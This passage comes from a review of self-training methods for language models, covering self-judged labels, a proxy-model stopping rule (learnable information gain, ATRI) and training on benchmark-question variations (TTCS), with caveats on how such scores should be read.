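| Model and training | Untrained | Self-judged | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one stage | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 4B, one stage with revision | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
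| 4B, two stages | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| 12B, one stage with revision | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Two stages of self-judged training achieved about 62% of the available gain for the 4-billion-parameter model, and self-judged training achieved 87% for the 12-billion one. The 44.8% score is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be, and the other three gave 40.1% to 43.7%. The 12B result is encouraging, but it was compared with only one stage of training on true answers. A second stage of that training raised the 4B model's score by almost seven points, so the larger model may have more left to gain than the table shows.

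It also mattered when the true answers were used. Self-judged training followed by true answers reached 53.3%, the same as using true answers in both stages. The reverse order reached 48.0% at best. Developers with few trusted answers may therefore do better saving them for the harder questions late in training, though the evidence comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

The 4B model could barely distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. In a sample of 50 of each, it accepted 26 correct solutions and 21 incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues measure noisy evaluators by *J*, the difference between these two acceptance rates, which here is only 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10. The share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also hardly changed after training. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that self-training mainly makes a model more consistent at problems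 it could already solve.

Scores on ordinary mathematics changed little. After self-judged training on a general set of reasoning problems, the 4B model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Qi and colleagues couldn't compare this with training on true answers, because many of the training problems had no answer that a program could check.

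### Stopping before the decline

A training loop that improves a model at first can make it worse later, so developers need to know when to stop. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on MATH problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. They tracked four signals that developers commonly watch: the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's outputs and two measures of how varied the wording was. All four fluctuated, but none indicated the decline in advance.

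Wang and colleagues call this run R-Zero in the main text, but in the appendix they identify it as "Vanilla", a simpler loop that they built themselves and graded against true answers. Their separate 15-round run of R-Zero peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and ended at 44.3%, so it declined later and much less than Vanilla did.

If true answers also determined the training rewards in the Vanilla loop, wrong labels can't explain its collapse. But a question that a model has just written doesn't come with a true answer, so it is unclear how that would work. The scores are also puzzling, because the untrained model scores 68.0% on MATH in the same paper's main results, far above the peak of this run. The two figures must come from different ways of testing, so the run is better evidence that scores rose and then fell than that the model improved on its untrained version.

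Wang and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no true answers. It measures how much each round's training data differs from the previous round's:

1. Take a small language model with 160 million parameters, called the proxy, and train it briefly on the questions and answers from the previous round.
2. Measure how hard the proxy finds it to predict that same text, as the average negative log-probability per token.
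3. Measure the same thing for the new round's text.
4. Subtract the old figure from the new one. The result, $C_t$, is what they call the learnable information gain.

Suppose the proxy's average loss is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new text. Then $C_t$ is 0.3, which suggests that the new text contains patterns the old text lacked. If the losses are 1.20 and 1.21, the new text is nearly a repeat of the old. Training stops when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. If the first value was 0.3, the threshold is 0.03.

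In the Vanilla run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues then applied the stopping rule to 15-round runs of six methods, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, without otherwise changing the training.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Average round | Average accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | 15 | 39.0% |
| Proxy model | 6.3 | 46.3% |
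| Validation set | 7.7 | 47.0% |
| Best score on the test | 7.7 | 47.2% |

The proxy rule recovered most of the accuracy lost in the extra rounds. The validation set did at least as well for every method, so it is the better choice for developers who have enough trusted problems. The proxy is more useful where nobody has reliable answers, and it adds only about 0.35 GPU-hours to a round that takes 8.2. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores raised the reported average by only 0.14 points over choosing them by the validation set, because these checkpoints differed in quality. The large biases calculated earlier apply to checkpoints that are equally good.

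Wang and colleagues also built the measure into a full training system, ATRI, which stops by the same rule and gives more weight to novel questions and answers. It averaged 53.6 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 50.2 without either feature. The stopping rule alone gave 52.5 and the weighting alone gave 51.3, so most of the improvement came from the stopping rule.

### What novelty can't detect

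The proxy measures whether text is new, not whether it is correct or useful. A wrong answer in a familiar style is as easy to predict as a right one, so we can't tell from $C_t$ that labels are getting worse. $C_t$ can also stay high while the questions get worse. If a proposer wrote more gibberish every round, the text would keep getting harder to predict and the rule would let training continue.

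The rule might also make the opposite error and stop training while the model still has plenty to learn. Shafayat and colleagues' models kept improving for hundreds of steps on a fixed set of problems, which would look nearly the same to the rule from one round to the next.

Even real changes in the data can cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy fits the previous round perfectly,

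$$C_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

The KL term measures how far the new round's text has moved from the old, and *H* measures how unpredictable each round's text is. If the proposer moves to a new topic but writes more repetitively, the two effects can cancel and make $C_t$ zero. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the data have stopped changing.

The measure also depends on the proxy being trained on the right kind of data. When Wang and colleagues switched a run from mathematics to programming and kept the old proxy, the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked. Retraining the proxy on the first round of programming data brought the alarm back to one round before the peak.

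Weighting questions by novelty carries a further risk. ATRI scales each question's effect on the proposer by how much harder the question is to predict than the previous round's average, so a strangely worded question can get a large weight without teaching the solver anything. Matching text lengths and standardising format barely changed the stopping decision, which suggests that accidental differences of this kind have little effect on it. But that check doesn't test a proposer that has learned to write this way because training rewarded unusual wording.

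### Practising on the test questions

Some systems deliberately train on the test questions. In *TTCS* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes variations on each benchmark question. The solver then practises on the variations and the original questions, with majority-vote answers as labels. The proposer's reward resembles R-Zero's, with an added penalty for copying the original question.

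The variations can stay close to the test. One AIME problem asks for the remainder when a complicated product involving a 13th root of unity is divided by 1,000. By round 10, the proposer had written a question with the same opening and final step, but about the sum of all 13 roots. That sum is always zero, so the new question is useless as preparation for the original despite the similar wording.

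The solver never sees the true answers, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. It does change what the score means. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, with accuracy averaged over 32 attempts:

| Questions used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| MATH-500 questions and variations | 12.9% |
| Three of the AIME questions and variations | 13.3% |
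| All 30 AIME questions and variations | 19.8% |

The 12.9% is the closest to an ordinary test score, because the solver practised on a different benchmark. The 19.8% measures how well the system does when it can study the exact questions in advance. That score is useful to someone with a fixed batch of hard problems and time to spend on them, but it doesn't predict how the model would do on next year's AIME.

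The gap between the two figures doesn't cleanly measure the advantage, because AIME questions are also harder than most of MATH-500 and may be better practice for a hard test. The result with three questions is also inconclusive, because those questions are a tenth of the test, and learning to solve just two of them reliably could account for the whole rise from 7.1% to 13.3%.

TTCS adapts the model to each benchmark separately, so its average of 41.5% over six benchmarks combines the scores of six different trained models. R-Zero averages 31.7% in the same comparison, but its proposer, unlike TTCS's, doesn't work from the test questions. A fairer experiment would adapt the model to half of a benchmark's questions and score it only on the other half.
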